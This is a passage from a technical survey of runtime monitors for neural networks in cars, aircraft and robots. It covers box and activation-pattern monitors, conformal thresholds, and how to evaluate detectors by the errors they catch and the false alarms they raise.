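Engineers can widen the ranges of a box, which has no Hamming radius to adjust. For every input outside the box, Henzinger and colleagues calculate how much all the ranges would have to grow to include it. Their example box runs from 0.3 to 0.52 for the first neuron and from 0.45 to 0.51 for the second, so its sides are 0.11 and 0.03 from its centre at (0.41, 0.48). An input at (0.53, 0.48) is 0.12 from the centre, so the box has to grow by about 9 per cent.

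In a test with five known and five unknown digits, enlarging the boxes by 9 per cent was just enough to remove every false alarm. This figure was chosen using the same images on which the false alarms were counted, so new images may still trigger a few. For traffic signs, where each class had fewer than 1,000 training images, the clustering was coarser and the boxes were enlarged by 10 per cent.

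Enlarging every neuron's range by the same factor adds less margin to narrow ranges. The input (0.41, 0.52) also lies 0.01 outside the example box, but including it requires an enlargement of 33 per cent. If a neuron has the same value for every training input in a cluster, its range has zero width and no factor can widen it. Wu and colleagues found that such ranges are common after clustering, so engineers should probably add a small fixed margin as well.

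Wu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA-BAM*, instead widened each range by a multiple of that value's standard deviation within the cluster. They had fine-tuned a small language model on medical exam questions and wanted a monitor to reject questions on other subjects, but not reworded medical ones. The table gives the share of questions that the monitor rejected:

| Range widened on each side by | Reworded medical questions | Anatomy | Nutrition | Law |
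|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 standard deviations | 64% | 84% | 95% | 92% |
| 0.4 standard deviations | 45% | 70% | 82% | 86% |
| 0.8 standard deviations | 16% | 39% | 52% | 68% |
| 1 standard deviation | 9% | 22% | 39% | 55% |
| Model retrained on rewordings, boxes set to accept 95% of medical questions | 3% | 55% | 91% | 95% |

The first four rows show the usual trade-off. The last row is better than the fourth in every column because the additional training made the model's internal values for a question and its rewording more similar, so the boxes did not have to be as loose to include the rewordings. This suggests that changing the network can achieve more than tuning the monitor, although the test used one model and only 100 questions per subject. Rejecting an anatomy question also may not count as a success, since a medical model may well know the answer.

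Another option is to keep the box unchanged and tolerate a few values outside it. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, count how many values lie outside each box of the predicted class and take the lowest count as the score. Engineers can then set the alarm threshold anywhere from one value outside the box to all of them. If they allow five, an input that raises an alarm must still differ from every recorded one in at least six values.

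### Whether more data can end false alarms

Henzinger and colleagues distinguish two causes of false alarms. If the new values lie just outside a box, the box is too tight and the remedy is to enlarge it. If they lie far outside, the network has processed the input in a way that never occurred in training, and the remedy is more data. False alarms vanish once no further input of a known class would enlarge the boxes, according to the proposition about converged abstractions.

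That point may never come. If inputs are independent and conditions don't change, then after N recorded inputs, the next one has at most a 1 in N + 1 chance of setting a new maximum for a given neuron. As the data set doubles, these chances add up to about 0.69 new maxima per neuron, whatever N is. Counting minima too, a layer of 40 neurons will produce, on average, up to about 55 new extremes as the data grow from 6,000 inputs to 12,000, and up to 55 more between 6 million and 12 million. False alarms become rarer, but they stop only if every neuron reaches a hard limit, such as the zero of a ReLU neuron.

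If 3,000 new independent inputs leave the boxes unchanged, engineers can claim with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 ordinary inputs would still enlarge them. The proposition covers only false alarms, however, and a box enlarged to include every unusual input in a huge data set will miss more of the inputs it should catch.

### A monitor that provably ignores small changes

In *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng (2020) reports that a monitor widened with validation data still raised too many false alarms on a race track in a laboratory of the supplier DENSO. Tiny variations, such as changes in daylight, caused them. He gives 1 per cent as an example of a false-alarm rate that is unacceptable for automated driving.

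Cheng's solution is to record the values that each training image could produce after any small change, as well as the actual values. Engineers choose a limit Δ for the change to each pixel. Interval propagation, which verifiers use to bound a network's output, then gives lower and upper bounds for every watched neuron. A box monitor stores these bounds in place of the single value. A pattern monitor stores 1 if the neuron is on throughout its range, 0 if it is off throughout, and "either" if it could be on or off.

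Suppose a training image has two pixels with values x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.5, and Δ is 0.1. The monitor watches three neurons, which are on when their sums are positive:

| Neuron's sum | Value for the training image | Range after changes of up to 0.1 | Stored bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ − x₂ | 0.1 | −0.1 to 0.3 | either |
| x₁ + x₂ | 1.1 | 0.9 to 1.3 | 1 |
| x₂ − 0.8 | −0.3 | −0.4 to −0.2 | 0 |

An ordinary monitor with a radius of 0 would store only the pattern 110, while the robust one stores 110 and 010. A new image with the values 0.52 and 0.58 produces 010, so only the ordinary monitor raises an alarm.

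If every pixel of a new image is within Δ of the same pixel in a training image, every neuron's value lies within its computed range. Each bit then either equals the stored one or belongs to a neuron marked "either", so the monitor raises no alarm. An alarm therefore means that no training image is within Δ of the new one.

A Hamming radius of 1 would also have accepted 010, but it would have accepted 100 and 111 too, which no change of up to 0.1 can produce. It would also raise an alarm if a tiny change flipped two bits. The robust construction allows either value for exactly the bits that the bounds leave undecided, however many there are.

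It also suits monitors that use several bits per neuron, where the Hamming distance is misleading. Suppose a neuron has two bits, and the thresholds between its four intervals are 0, 1 and 2. If the computed range is 0.7 to 1.2, the monitor stores both 01 (between 0 and 1) and 10 (between 1 and 2). If a layer's three neurons have two, three and one possible intervals, the training image contributes 2 × 3 × 1 = 6 patterns.

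The guarantee may cover a slightly darker picture, since every pixel can stay within Δ, but it doesn't cover moving the camera sideways by one pixel, which changes the values along every sharp edge by far more. The bounds also become looser with each layer, so in a deep network most bits may end up as "either", and the monitor accepts nearly everything. Cheng therefore allows engineers to apply Δ to the values of a later layer instead of the pixels. This keeps the bounds tighter, but the guarantee then covers small changes in that layer, and nobody knows exactly which changes in the picture these correspond to.

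The monitor should also raise an alarm when a small change makes the network fail. But it never will if an attacker alters a training image by less than Δ at each pixel.

On the race track, a network computed waypoints from camera images. The best ordinary monitor raised false alarms on 0.62 per cent of images, and the robust construction reduced this to 0.125 per cent. The detection rate for darkness, a construction site and ice on the track stayed roughly the same. At 10 images a second, false alarms would fall from one every 16 seconds to one every 80 seconds, which would still be too often for most drivers.

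Cheng calls the evaluation preliminary and doesn't give the number of images. The two rates would fit five false alarms from the ordinary monitor and one from the robust monitor in 800 images. If those were the counts, the size of the improvement is very uncertain. The robust monitor can't raise more false alarms than the ordinary one, because it accepts everything the ordinary one accepts. Some other monitors in the test had no false alarms, but they also raised hardly any alarms in the unusual scenes.

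### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

Unlike these methods, conformal prediction lets engineers choose a false-alarm rate and be sure of getting it, under one assumption. It works with any score that is higher for more unusual inputs, such as the Mahalanobis distance or the number of values outside a box.

Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, explain the method. Engineers set aside n ordinary inputs that played no part in training, called the calibration set, and compute their scores. For each new input, the monitor then calculates

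p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1)

and raises an alarm if p is at most α, the false-alarm rate that the engineers accept. With 999 calibration inputs and α = 1 per cent, it raises an alarm when at most nine calibration scores are as high as the new one. An ordinary new input is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so its chance of being among the top ten is 1 per cent.

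The guarantee assumes that the calibration inputs and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that they would be just as probable in any other order. The scores can follow any distribution. Even scores drawn at random have the same guaranteed false-alarm rate, because the guarantee doesn't cover how well the monitor detects problems.

The smallest possible p is 1/(n + 1), so a low false-alarm rate requires many calibration inputs. To match the race track's 0.125 per cent, engineers would need at least 799. The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, and *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) describes how much the rate varies between sets. With α = 1 per cent, the rate lies between about 0.5 and 1.7 per cent for 95 per cent of calibration sets of 999 inputs, and between about 0.8 and 1.2 per cent for the same share of sets of 9,999. Novello and colleagues confirmed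 this kind of spread with 53 calibration sets, each containing 10,000 pictures of house numbers.

A safety case needs a statement about the false-alarm rate for the particular calibration set that the engineers have. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) shows how to obtain one by searching for a stricter threshold. To be 95 per cent sure that the false-alarm rate is at most 1 per cent, engineers with 999 calibration inputs should allow an alarm only when at most four calibration scores are as high as the new input's score. This halves the average false-alarm rate to 0.5 per cent but makes the monitor less sensitive.

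How often false alarms occur depends on the false-alarm rate per check and how often the monitor checks. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) uses a rate of 0.1 per cent for readings taken every 10 seconds, which gives one false alarm in about three hours. For a camera that takes 10 pictures a second, the same rate gives one every 100 seconds. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) instead calibrates its robot monitor on complete successful runs, so the chosen rate limits the share of successful runs with any false alarm, however many steps each run has.

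### When conditions change

Exchangeability fails when operation differs from calibration, which is exactly when engineers most need the monitor. Researchers have developed several versions of the method for changing conditions, and each replaces exchangeability with another assumption:

| Method | Guarantee | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern or box monitor | Every alarm is on values that the training data did not produce | None about new inputs |
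| Robust pattern or box monitor | Also no alarm within Δ of a training input | None about new inputs |
| Conformal threshold | The chosen false-alarm rate, on average | Exchangeability |
| Weighted conformal | The same after a change in the mix of conditions | Correct weights, and calibration data for every condition |
| Robust conformal | At least the chosen success rate | The change stays within a stated limit |
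| Adaptive conformal | The chosen success rate in the long run | The system later finds out whether it was right |

In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) tested three of these on simulated cars. Their monitor predicts how close the car will come to an obstacle in the next five steps and subtracts a conformal margin, which is meant to cover the prediction error 90 per cent of the time. For a small car in a corridor, the plain conformal margin covered the error 92 per cent of the time in familiar conditions, but only 72 per cent with strong noise in the laser readings. On a race track, it covered the error 83 per cent of the time with one other vehicle and 64 per cent with up to five.

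Robust conformal prediction did worse, with 41 per cent for the small car even in familiar conditions. Lin and colleagues attribute this to a shift they estimated at 0.142, above the maximum of 0.1 allowed for a 90 per cent target. This can't be the whole explanation, because a robust margin should be at least as wide as a plain one from the same calibration data and so should succeed at least as often. The low figure may come from the implementation. The estimated shift still shows that even supposedly familiar data can break the assumption.

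Adaptive conformal prediction widens the margin after each failure and narrows it slightly after each success. It met its guarantee in all of Lin's tests, but the guarantee applies only to long-run averages. With the settings used in those tests, the success rate over T steps is at least 90 per cent minus 21/T. For a run of 200 steps, the longest allowed for the small car, the minimum is 79.5 per cent, and the failures may all occur in the same corner. The method also needs feedback soon after each prediction on whether it was correct. A car can measure how close it came to a wall, but a pedestrian detector has no way to identify the pedestrians it missed.

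Weighting gives more influence to calibration inputs that resemble current conditions, so rainy pictures count for more if it rains more in operation than in the calibration data. The main requirement, according to *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), is that every condition in operation must also occur in the calibration data. If those data contain no snow, weighting cannot correct for snow in operation. *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (2026) describes a further problem. The new input also has a weight, and if this is large, p can never become small. For example, if 999 calibration inputs have a weight of 1 each and the new one has 111, p is at least 111/1,110, or 10 per cent, and a monitor set to 1 per cent cannot raise an alarm. Adding random numbers to p removes this lower limit but makes the decisions inconsistent.

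A monitor can adjust its own threshold, raising it after each alarm and lowering it slightly after each quiet step. This keeps the long-run alarm rate at the chosen level without any labels, however the conditions change, but it also makes the monitor adapt to lasting faults. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (Atarmla, 2026) calculates how many additional alarms such a fault causes before the threshold adapts. Suppose the target is 1 per cent and the step size is 0.05, so that an alarm raises the threshold by 0.0495 and a quiet step lowers it by 0.0005. A fault that suddenly raises all scores by 2 causes 2/0.05 = 40 additional alarms. After that, the threshold has risen to match the higher scores, and the alarm rate returns to 1 per cent with the fault still present.

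A slow fault is harder to detect than a sudden one. If dirt on a lens raises the score by 0.0001 per picture, the alarm rate barely changes, settling at 1.2 per cent however dirty the lens becomes. At 10 pictures a second, the score rises by 10 in less than three hours, five times as much as in the sudden fault. A box monitor that automatically added new values to its boxes would have the same weakness.

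Atarmla also proves a limit on every monitor. Suppose a monitor must tolerate any harmless drift in the score up to a certain speed. If a fault raises the score at twice that speed while harmless drift lowers it at the permitted speed, the data look the same as a harmless rise at the permitted speed, so no monitor can flag the fault and tolerate the harmless rise. Engineers who use a self-adjusting threshold should therefore keep a fixed one beside it. The fixed threshold will also flag harmless drift that goes far enough, but someone can then inspect the lens.

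## Testing whether the monitor works

A monitor with a guaranteed false-alarm rate may still catch nothing, so engineers also have to test what it detects. The result depends on whether they want it to catch unfamiliar inputs or wrong decisions.

### Unfamiliar inputs or wrong decisions

Suppose engineers test a network on 1,000 pictures. They took 100 of them in fog, which never occurs in the training data:

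| | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar picture | 855 | 45 |
| Picture in fog | 60 | 40 |

A monitor that raises an alarm on exactly the 100 foggy pictures detects unfamiliar inputs perfectly, but it catches only 40 of the network's 85 errors, and its other 60 alarms are on correct decisions. If it instead flagged exactly the 85 errors, it would detect wrong decisions perfectly but miss 60 of the foggy pictures.

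Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that engineers should judge monitors by how well they catch the network's errors, because errors are what cause harm. An input's unfamiliarity is only a stand-in for error and is hard to define. When Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 photographs in three steps, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7 per cent to 80.4, 55.2 and then 37.9, but nobody can say at which step the photographs became unfamiliar. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose alarm thresholds, judges monitors by errors for the same reason.

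Guérin and colleagues also calculated how many errors a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would catch. They used two networks and three collections of familiar pictures, pairing each collection with nine kinds of unfamiliar input (pictures from other data sets, distorted pictures and deliberate attacks), which gave 54 scenarios. Pictures from other data sets should suit such a detector best, because the network has no right answer to give and is always wrong. Even on these, the perfect detector missed more than 7 per cent of all errors in most scenarios. It did worse on distortions and attacks.

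The 7 per cent probably understates the problem, because the test sets contained so many foreign pictures. A network with 93.7 per cent accuracy makes 630 errors on 10,000 familiar pictures. With 10,000 foreign pictures added, the perfect detector catches 10,000 of 10,630 errors, or 94 per cent. With only 100 added, which is closer to what most products will receive, it catches 100 of 730, or 14 per cent.

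The choice of aim also changes which monitor looks best. Among six monitors, the box monitor caught the largest share of errors, but it didn't stand out at detecting unfamiliar inputs. The comparison put it at a slight disadvantage because it had no threshold to adjust, while the other five used the best possible threshold, which nobody can find without knowing the answers. Guérin and colleagues also confirmed that it helps to build the boxes only from correctly classified training images. This raised the average share of errors caught from 75 to 77 per cent, while the share of alarms that were on errors stayed at about 68 per cent.

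There is still a case for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Engineers who have tested a network only in clear weather don't know how often it is right in fog, so a correct answer there may be luck, and the car should slow down anyway as a precaution. But this only works if the monitor can detect unfamiliar inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that a monitor based on a classifier's internal values or confidence can't do so reliably. They trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart and then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so both produced similar internal values, and the Mahalanobis detector separated dogs from familiar pictures barely better than guessing. A box around the values for cats would presumably contain the values for many dogs too.

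*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, including Guérin, 2026) suggests dividing the work among three kinds of monitor. The first uses other sensors to check whether the system is within its operational design domain. The second looks for unfamiliar images using the images alone. The third covers any monitor that reads the network's internal values or outputs, as pattern and box monitors do. These monitors are meant to catch errors, so engineers should test them on errors. This division seems right to me only if all three kinds work, and the paper's own results, below, leave that open.

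### Detection rate, false alarms and precision

The detection rate is the share of alarm-worthy inputs that trigger an alarm, and the miss rate is the share that don't. The false-alarm rate is the share of other inputs that trigger one. Precision is the share of alarms that are justified. All four measures depend on whether "alarm-worthy" means unfamiliar or misclassified.

A monitor's detection rate is informative only alongside its false-alarm rate. In one experiment in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022), a monitor that used the network's internal values caught 23 per cent of the errors on a mixture of normal and altered photographs. It also rejected 23 per cent of the correct decisions, so it did no better than raising alarms at random.

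Most comparisons use the AUROC, the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Suppose four familiar inputs score 1, 2, 3 and 5, and two unfamiliar ones score 4 and 6. The unfamiliar input has the higher score in seven of the eight pairs, so the AUROC is 0.875.

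The AUROC covers all thresholds, but a product uses only one. One monitor might score 80 per cent of unfamiliar inputs above every familiar one and rank the rest at random, giving an AUROC of 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. Another might score every unfamiliar input above 90 per cent of the familiar ones and below the remaining 10 per cent, which also gives 0.9. If engineers can accept false alarms on 1 per cent of familiar inputs, the first monitor detects about 80 per cent of the unfamiliar inputs and the second detects none.

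The AUROC also does not reflect how rare the hazard is. If one picture in 10,000 shows a hazard, a very good monitor with a detection rate of 95 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would detect 95 of the 100 hazards in a million pictures and raise 9,999 false alarms on the other 999,900. Its precision would be 95/10,094, or 0.9 per cent. On a test set in which half the pictures show hazards, the same monitor has a precision of 99 per cent. For even half of its alarms to be correct in operation, its false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500.

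### How many errors get through

What matters for safety is how often the network is wrong and the monitor stays silent:

undetected error rate = error rate × miss rate

The digit network misclassifies 1.19 per cent of its inputs, and a monitor with a Hamming radius of 0 misses 31 per cent of those errors, so undetected errors make up about 0.37 per cent of all inputs (1.19 per cent × 31 per cent). The miss rate has to be measured on the network's errors, because the product would be meaningless with a miss rate measured on foreign pictures.

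By the same formula, improving the network can help more than improving the monitor. If a network has a 5 per cent error rate and its monitor misses a fifth of the errors, the undetected error rate is 1 per cent. If the network's error rate is 1.5 per cent, the undetected error rate is only 0.9 per cent, even if the monitor misses three fifths of the errors. Engineers have to measure the miss rate again for each network, because the errors that remain after an improvement may be harder to catch.

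Rueß would accept no less than 99.9999 per cent accuracy from a traffic-sign reader. If the network alone is right 98 per cent of the time, a monitor can miss at most one in 20,000 of the network's errors to reach that target. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, engineers would have to test the monitor on about 60,000 independent errors without it missing any. A network with a 2 per cent error rate would make that many errors in about three million test pictures. Testing a network that reached the target without a monitor would take just as many pictures, so adding a monitor doesn't reduce the testing needed.

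Guerin and colleagues use three measures, each a share of all inputs. Safety gain is the share on which the monitor catches an error, residual hazard is the share on which it misses one, and availability cost is the share on which it rejects a correct decision. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses the same measures to test a monitor for a driving system.

Dario and colleagues applied them to a network that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. The network was wrong on 20.2 per cent of 2,212 synthetic test images. Dividing the published figures by the shares of wrong and right decisions gives:

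| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct decisions rejected | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft's position and angles | 23% | 20% | 22% |
| Brightness, saturation, entropy and edges of the image | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| Box monitor | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| All three together | 48% | 39% | 24% |

Of the three monitors, only the box monitor is clearly better than chance here. Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement each other, because their combined safety gain is nearly the sum of their separate gains. But random alarms would also have a precision of 20 per cent, and adding more random alarms would also catch more errors. Even with all three monitors, errors go undetected on 10.5 per cent of the images, and Dario and colleagues accept that the monitors reject too many correct decisions for use in a safety-critical system.

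A monitor can also catch most of a network's errors and still fail to prevent many accidents. Guerin and colleagues simulated 53 drives in which a pedestrian steps out between parked cars. The monitor caught about three quarters of the pedestrian detector's errors on individual pictures and rejected only 9 per cent of its correct results. But it prevented only half of the accidents, and it cut driving time by 80 per cent because any alarm stopped the car for the rest of the drive. Even an independent 1 per cent chance of a false alarm on each of a drive's 220 pictures would end 89 per cent of drives early.

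In another of their tests, a drone had to choose where to make an emergency landing. The monitor caught 80 per cent of the unsafe places that the network proposed, but it reduced the danger of the final landing by only about a third. If the monitor rejects a safe place, the drone may have nowhere better to land.

### Where the test inputs come from

Henzinger and colleagues tested their box monitor by training a network on only some of a dataset's classes, such as the digits 0 to 4, and then showing it all of them. They repeated this with different numbers of known classes on digits, clothing, CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. They counted every wrong decision as one that should raise an alarm, including mistakes on known classes.

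Henzinger and colleagues compared the box monitor with alarms triggered by a softmax confidence below 0.9 or 0.99. These thresholds performed poorly when the network knew only a few classes. This might be partly because confidence can't fall below 0.5 with two classes, so they rescaled the thresholds, turning 0.9 into 0.95 for two classes, but the results were still poor. A network trained on three kinds of clothing tended to classify a fourth kind with near-total confidence as well. Using several layers helped the box monitor most when there were few known classes. Combining the monitor with a confidence threshold brought no clear improvement.

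Left-out classes make a fairly demanding test because the new pictures have the same size, style and background as the old ones, so the monitor has to detect the new object itself. But the test doesn't show how the monitor handles fog or a dirty lens, and the network tested differs from the one in the product because it wasn't trained on all of the product's classes. The result also depends on which class is left out. For Li and colleagues' network, ships would probably have been much easier to tell from cats than dogs were.

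Foreign data sets are more convenient, since engineers can test the finished network on an existing collection. But two collections usually differ in many ways unrelated to the hazard. For example, handwritten digits are bright strokes on a black background, so a program that only measured average brightness could tell most photographs from digits. It would score very well in such a test but be useless for detecting an unknown letter.

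A single foreign data set is especially misleading if engineers also use it to improve the monitor. Li and colleagues restricted the Mahalanobis detector to the directions in its internal values that best separated familiar pictures from one foreign set. This raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But a network did worse on other foreign sets when the directions had been chosen for one.

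Pictures from outside the training dataset may still show objects the network was trained to recognise. *Monitizer* points out that a network trained on CIFAR-10 might label a traffic sign with a truck on it "truck". That answer is correct, so an alarm on it shouldn't count as a success.

Artificial distortions avoid this problem. Engineers can add fog, blur or noise to pictures that already have labels, so they know whether the network is still right. They can also increase the distortion step by step. On the runway images with medium fog, the monitor based on brightness and similar properties caught 76 per cent of the network's errors but also rejected 79 per cent of its correct decisions. It detected the fog well but didn't help identify which foggy pictures the network would get wrong.

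With the strongest noise, the runway network was wrong on 82 per cent of the images, and the box monitor caught only 6 per cent of those errors. This monitor checks the internal values behind each runway the network detects, so it probably has nothing to check when noise makes the network detect no runway. Testing only on clean images would not have revealed this weakness. However, simulated fog may look quite unlike real fog, and a monitor can learn to detect the simulation.

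The most realistic test uses recordings of conditions outside the operational design domain, such as the darkness, construction site and ice on DENSO's laboratory track. In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) tested six detection methods on photographs of plant diseases, in which the unfamiliar pictures differed naturally from the familiar ones. Some methods became unstable when trained on this moderately large data set, a problem that Shah says the literature hardly mentions.

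Recordings are expensive, so there are usually few. Even if a monitor detects all 20 independent construction sites in the recordings, its miss rate could be as high as 14 per cent. The recordings also contain only departures that somebody thought of or happened to encounter while driving.

### Does any monitor win throughout?

*Monitizer* supplies 9 data sets and 15 networks for comparing its 19 monitors. A user might want to detect as many blurry pictures as possible while accepting at least 70 per cent of ordinary ones. The tool tries settings at random, on a grid or by following the gradient, and keeps the best. Users can also weight several kinds of unfamiliar input differently and see the trade-offs of each choice.

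Its comparison on a digit network includes these AUROC values, for monitors with default settings:

| Unfamiliar images | Softmax confidence | GradNorm | Gaussian monitor | Mahalanobis, graphics processor | Mahalanobis, ordinary processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with random noise | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Digits with more contrast | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Digits with inverted colours | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
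| Japanese characters | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.98 | 0.53 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.46 |

No monitor was best on every test. GradNorm, which uses the size of the network's gradient, was the best on noise but tied for worst on inverted digits.

Some of the numbers look wrong, however. An AUROC of 0 means that the monitor ranked every inverted digit as more normal than every ordinary digit, so reversing its score would separate the two perfectly. In a separate test with tuned settings, the Gaussian monitor flagged every inverted digit and 99 per cent of the photographs while accepting 71 per cent of ordinary digits, so its score in the table was probably reversed. Reversing GradNorm's score wouldn't make it the best monitor, because its AUROC on noise would fall from 0.89 to 0.11.

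The last two columns are more worrying, because they show the same detector running on the same images on two different processors. The processors' rounding differed by up to about a millionth, and calculating the covariance matrix magnified that difference enormously, so engineers should test a monitor on the hardware that will run it.

Tuning can matter as much as the choice of monitor. *Monitizer* tuned four monitors by random search to detect CIFAR-10 photographs while accepting at least 70 per cent of digits:

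| Monitor | Photographs flagged | Ordinary digits flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 99% | 29% |
| Energy (a score computed from all the raw scores) | 17% | 3% |
| ODIN | 2% | 17% |
| Box | 0% | 9% |

The Gaussian monitor, which two of *Monitizer*'s makers had helped to invent, performed best by a wide margin, but its false alarm rate was close to the allowed maximum. Strangely, the box monitor flagged ordinary digits more often than photographs. The random search may have found bad settings for it. When the objective was to detect Japanese characters, the box monitor did better than the other three on noisy and distorted digits, except inverted ones. Differences between tuned monitors therefore partly reflect how lucky the search was with each.

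Newer benchmarks also find no detector that is best overall, and they partly explain why. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared detectors on four collections of photographs and sorted foreign data sets into near, middle and far by how much their content differed from the training pictures. Simple scores based on the output probabilities were best at finding wrong decisions on familiar pictures, for both convolutional networks and transformers.

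On unfamiliar pictures, the ranking of detectors depended on the network and on how far the pictures were from the training data. With convolutional networks, scores based on the gap between the top classes did best on data sets close to the training data. Detectors that use the geometry of the last layer's internal values became more competitive as the pictures differed more from that data. With transformers, the best detectors mostly measured how much of an input's internal values the usual patterns of variation fail to explain. Activation-based methods therefore rank among the best for unfamiliar inputs, but the ones Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier name are distance and reconstruction scores, which lack the containment guarantee of a box or pattern monitor.

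They also predicted a shortlist of detectors for a new network from eight measurements of how tightly the network groups its training data by class, without using any unfamiliar pictures. Compared with always using the best single detector, the shortlist cut the average shortfall from the ideal choice by 55 to 80 per cent. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit because they are based on the best detector on the shortlist, which engineers would still have to identify.

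Other results that Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite also suggest that no single detector is best everywhere. Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 detectors on 56 networks that shared one design and differed only in their training, and no detector was best for all of them. In medical imaging, detectors based on internal values did best in one benchmark, while in another nothing beat softmax confidence across all causes of failure. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proposes a new detector and reports good average results on CIFAR and ImageNet, but acknowledges that the detector isn't the best on every data set.

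### Keeping the test honest

Engineers who choose a threshold on the test images will overestimate how well the monitor works, so they need separate images for tuning and testing. A random split may not separate them enough. Dario and colleagues had many pictures of each runway, and a random split would have put near-copies on both sides. They split by runway instead, with 22 runways for training, 5 for validation and 79 others for testing. Images from a car could similarly be split by road or by day.

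Trying many monitors on one test set causes a similar problem. Suppose 19 monitors all have a true detection rate of 80 per cent, and engineers test them on 100 unfamiliar pictures. If the results were independent, the best would score about 87 per cent on average, by luck. Monitors tested on the same pictures tend to succeed and fail on the same ones, which makes the effect smaller, but the best monitor still needs to be tested again on new pictures.

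*Monitizer* keeps its validation and test images separate, but both can contain the same kind of novelty. Tuning a monitor on some CIFAR-10 photographs and testing it on others shows only that it detects CIFAR-10 photographs. In operation, the dangerous input may be of a kind that nobody collected. Engineers can imitate this by tuning the monitor on noise and blur, testing it on fog, and then repeating the process with a different kind left out each time. They should report the worst result as well as the average, because a monitor that detects four kinds perfectly and misses the fifth entirely still averages 80 per cent.

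It also helps to hold back one kind of novelty until the monitor's design is final. It can be used as a fair test only once, because a team that changes the monitor after a poor result has started tuning the monitor to that novelty.

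## Running the monitor in operation

An alarm makes a system safer only if it leads to a useful response. The system can reject the network's decision, switch to another sensor or controller, slow down, or call a person. Which of these works depends mostly on how quickly the situation can become dangerous.

Rejecting the decision is enough when nothing is urgent. A screening program can leave a retinal photograph unclassified and pass it to a doctor, so a false alarm takes a few minutes of the doctor's time. Because a car can't leave the road ahead unclassified, it needs a second source of information. This source should preferably fail for different reasons, since fog that obscures one camera's view will probably also obscure the view of the camera next to it.

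Cao and colleagues tested an emergency stop on a robot arm with a learned controller. They introduced faults such as rotating every movement command by 90 or 180 degrees, or pushing the hand with a constant force. When their monitor raised an alarm, the arm stopped and locked its joints. The arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs without the stop, and in 19 with it. In one run, the alarm came at step 154, and the arm would otherwise have left the workspace at step 206. In some other runs, the arm left within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had enough evidence to raise an alarm.

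Stopping the arm did not help it complete its task. It succeeded in 6.7 per cent of the faulty runs without the stop and 5.6 per cent with it. Cao and colleagues then used the recorded runs to correct the controller's outputs, after which the arm completed 56 per cent of the tasks and left the workspace only once.

### The time budget

In their tutorial, Cheng and colleagues give ten images a second as a realistic rate for a car's perception system. The car keeps moving between the first wrong decision and the alarm, so a correct alarm can still come too late.

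Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, when its network stops detecting a pedestrian 20 metres ahead. Braking at 8 m/s² on a dry road takes 13.9²/(2 × 8) = 12.1 metres. If the brakes need 0.2 seconds to respond, the car covers another 2.8 metres before it starts to slow. That leaves 5.1 metres, or 0.37 seconds at that speed, so the monitor must raise the alarm by the fourth picture.

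On a wet road, where the car may brake at only 5 m/s², it needs 22 metres to stop, and even an alarm on the first picture is too late. At 30 km/h on the same wet road, the alarm can come as late as the fourteenth picture. This is a good reason for the car to slow down as soon as conditions look unusual, before anything has gone wrong. A driver who takes five seconds to react at 50 km/h travels 69 metres in that time, so alerting the driver is no substitute for slowing down early.

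A monitor that brakes hard on every suspicious picture will brake far too often, so engineers usually combine several pictures. Sateesan and Dushku (2026), in *TERMon*, raise an alarm when their monitor flags at least two of the last three inputs, and also consider requiring four of the last six. Their monitor flags 1.03 per cent of ordinary inputs. It flags 66.5 per cent of inputs in the least visible of the harmful faults they tested. If a car's monitor had the same rates and each picture were independent of the others, the rules would compare as follows:

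| Alarm when the monitor flags | Average time to a false alarm | Alarm by the 4th picture of a fault | Alarm by the 12th picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any picture | 10 seconds | 99% | almost 100% |
| Two of the last three | 8 minutes | 84% | at least 99% |
| Four of the last six | 256 hours | 20% | 94% |

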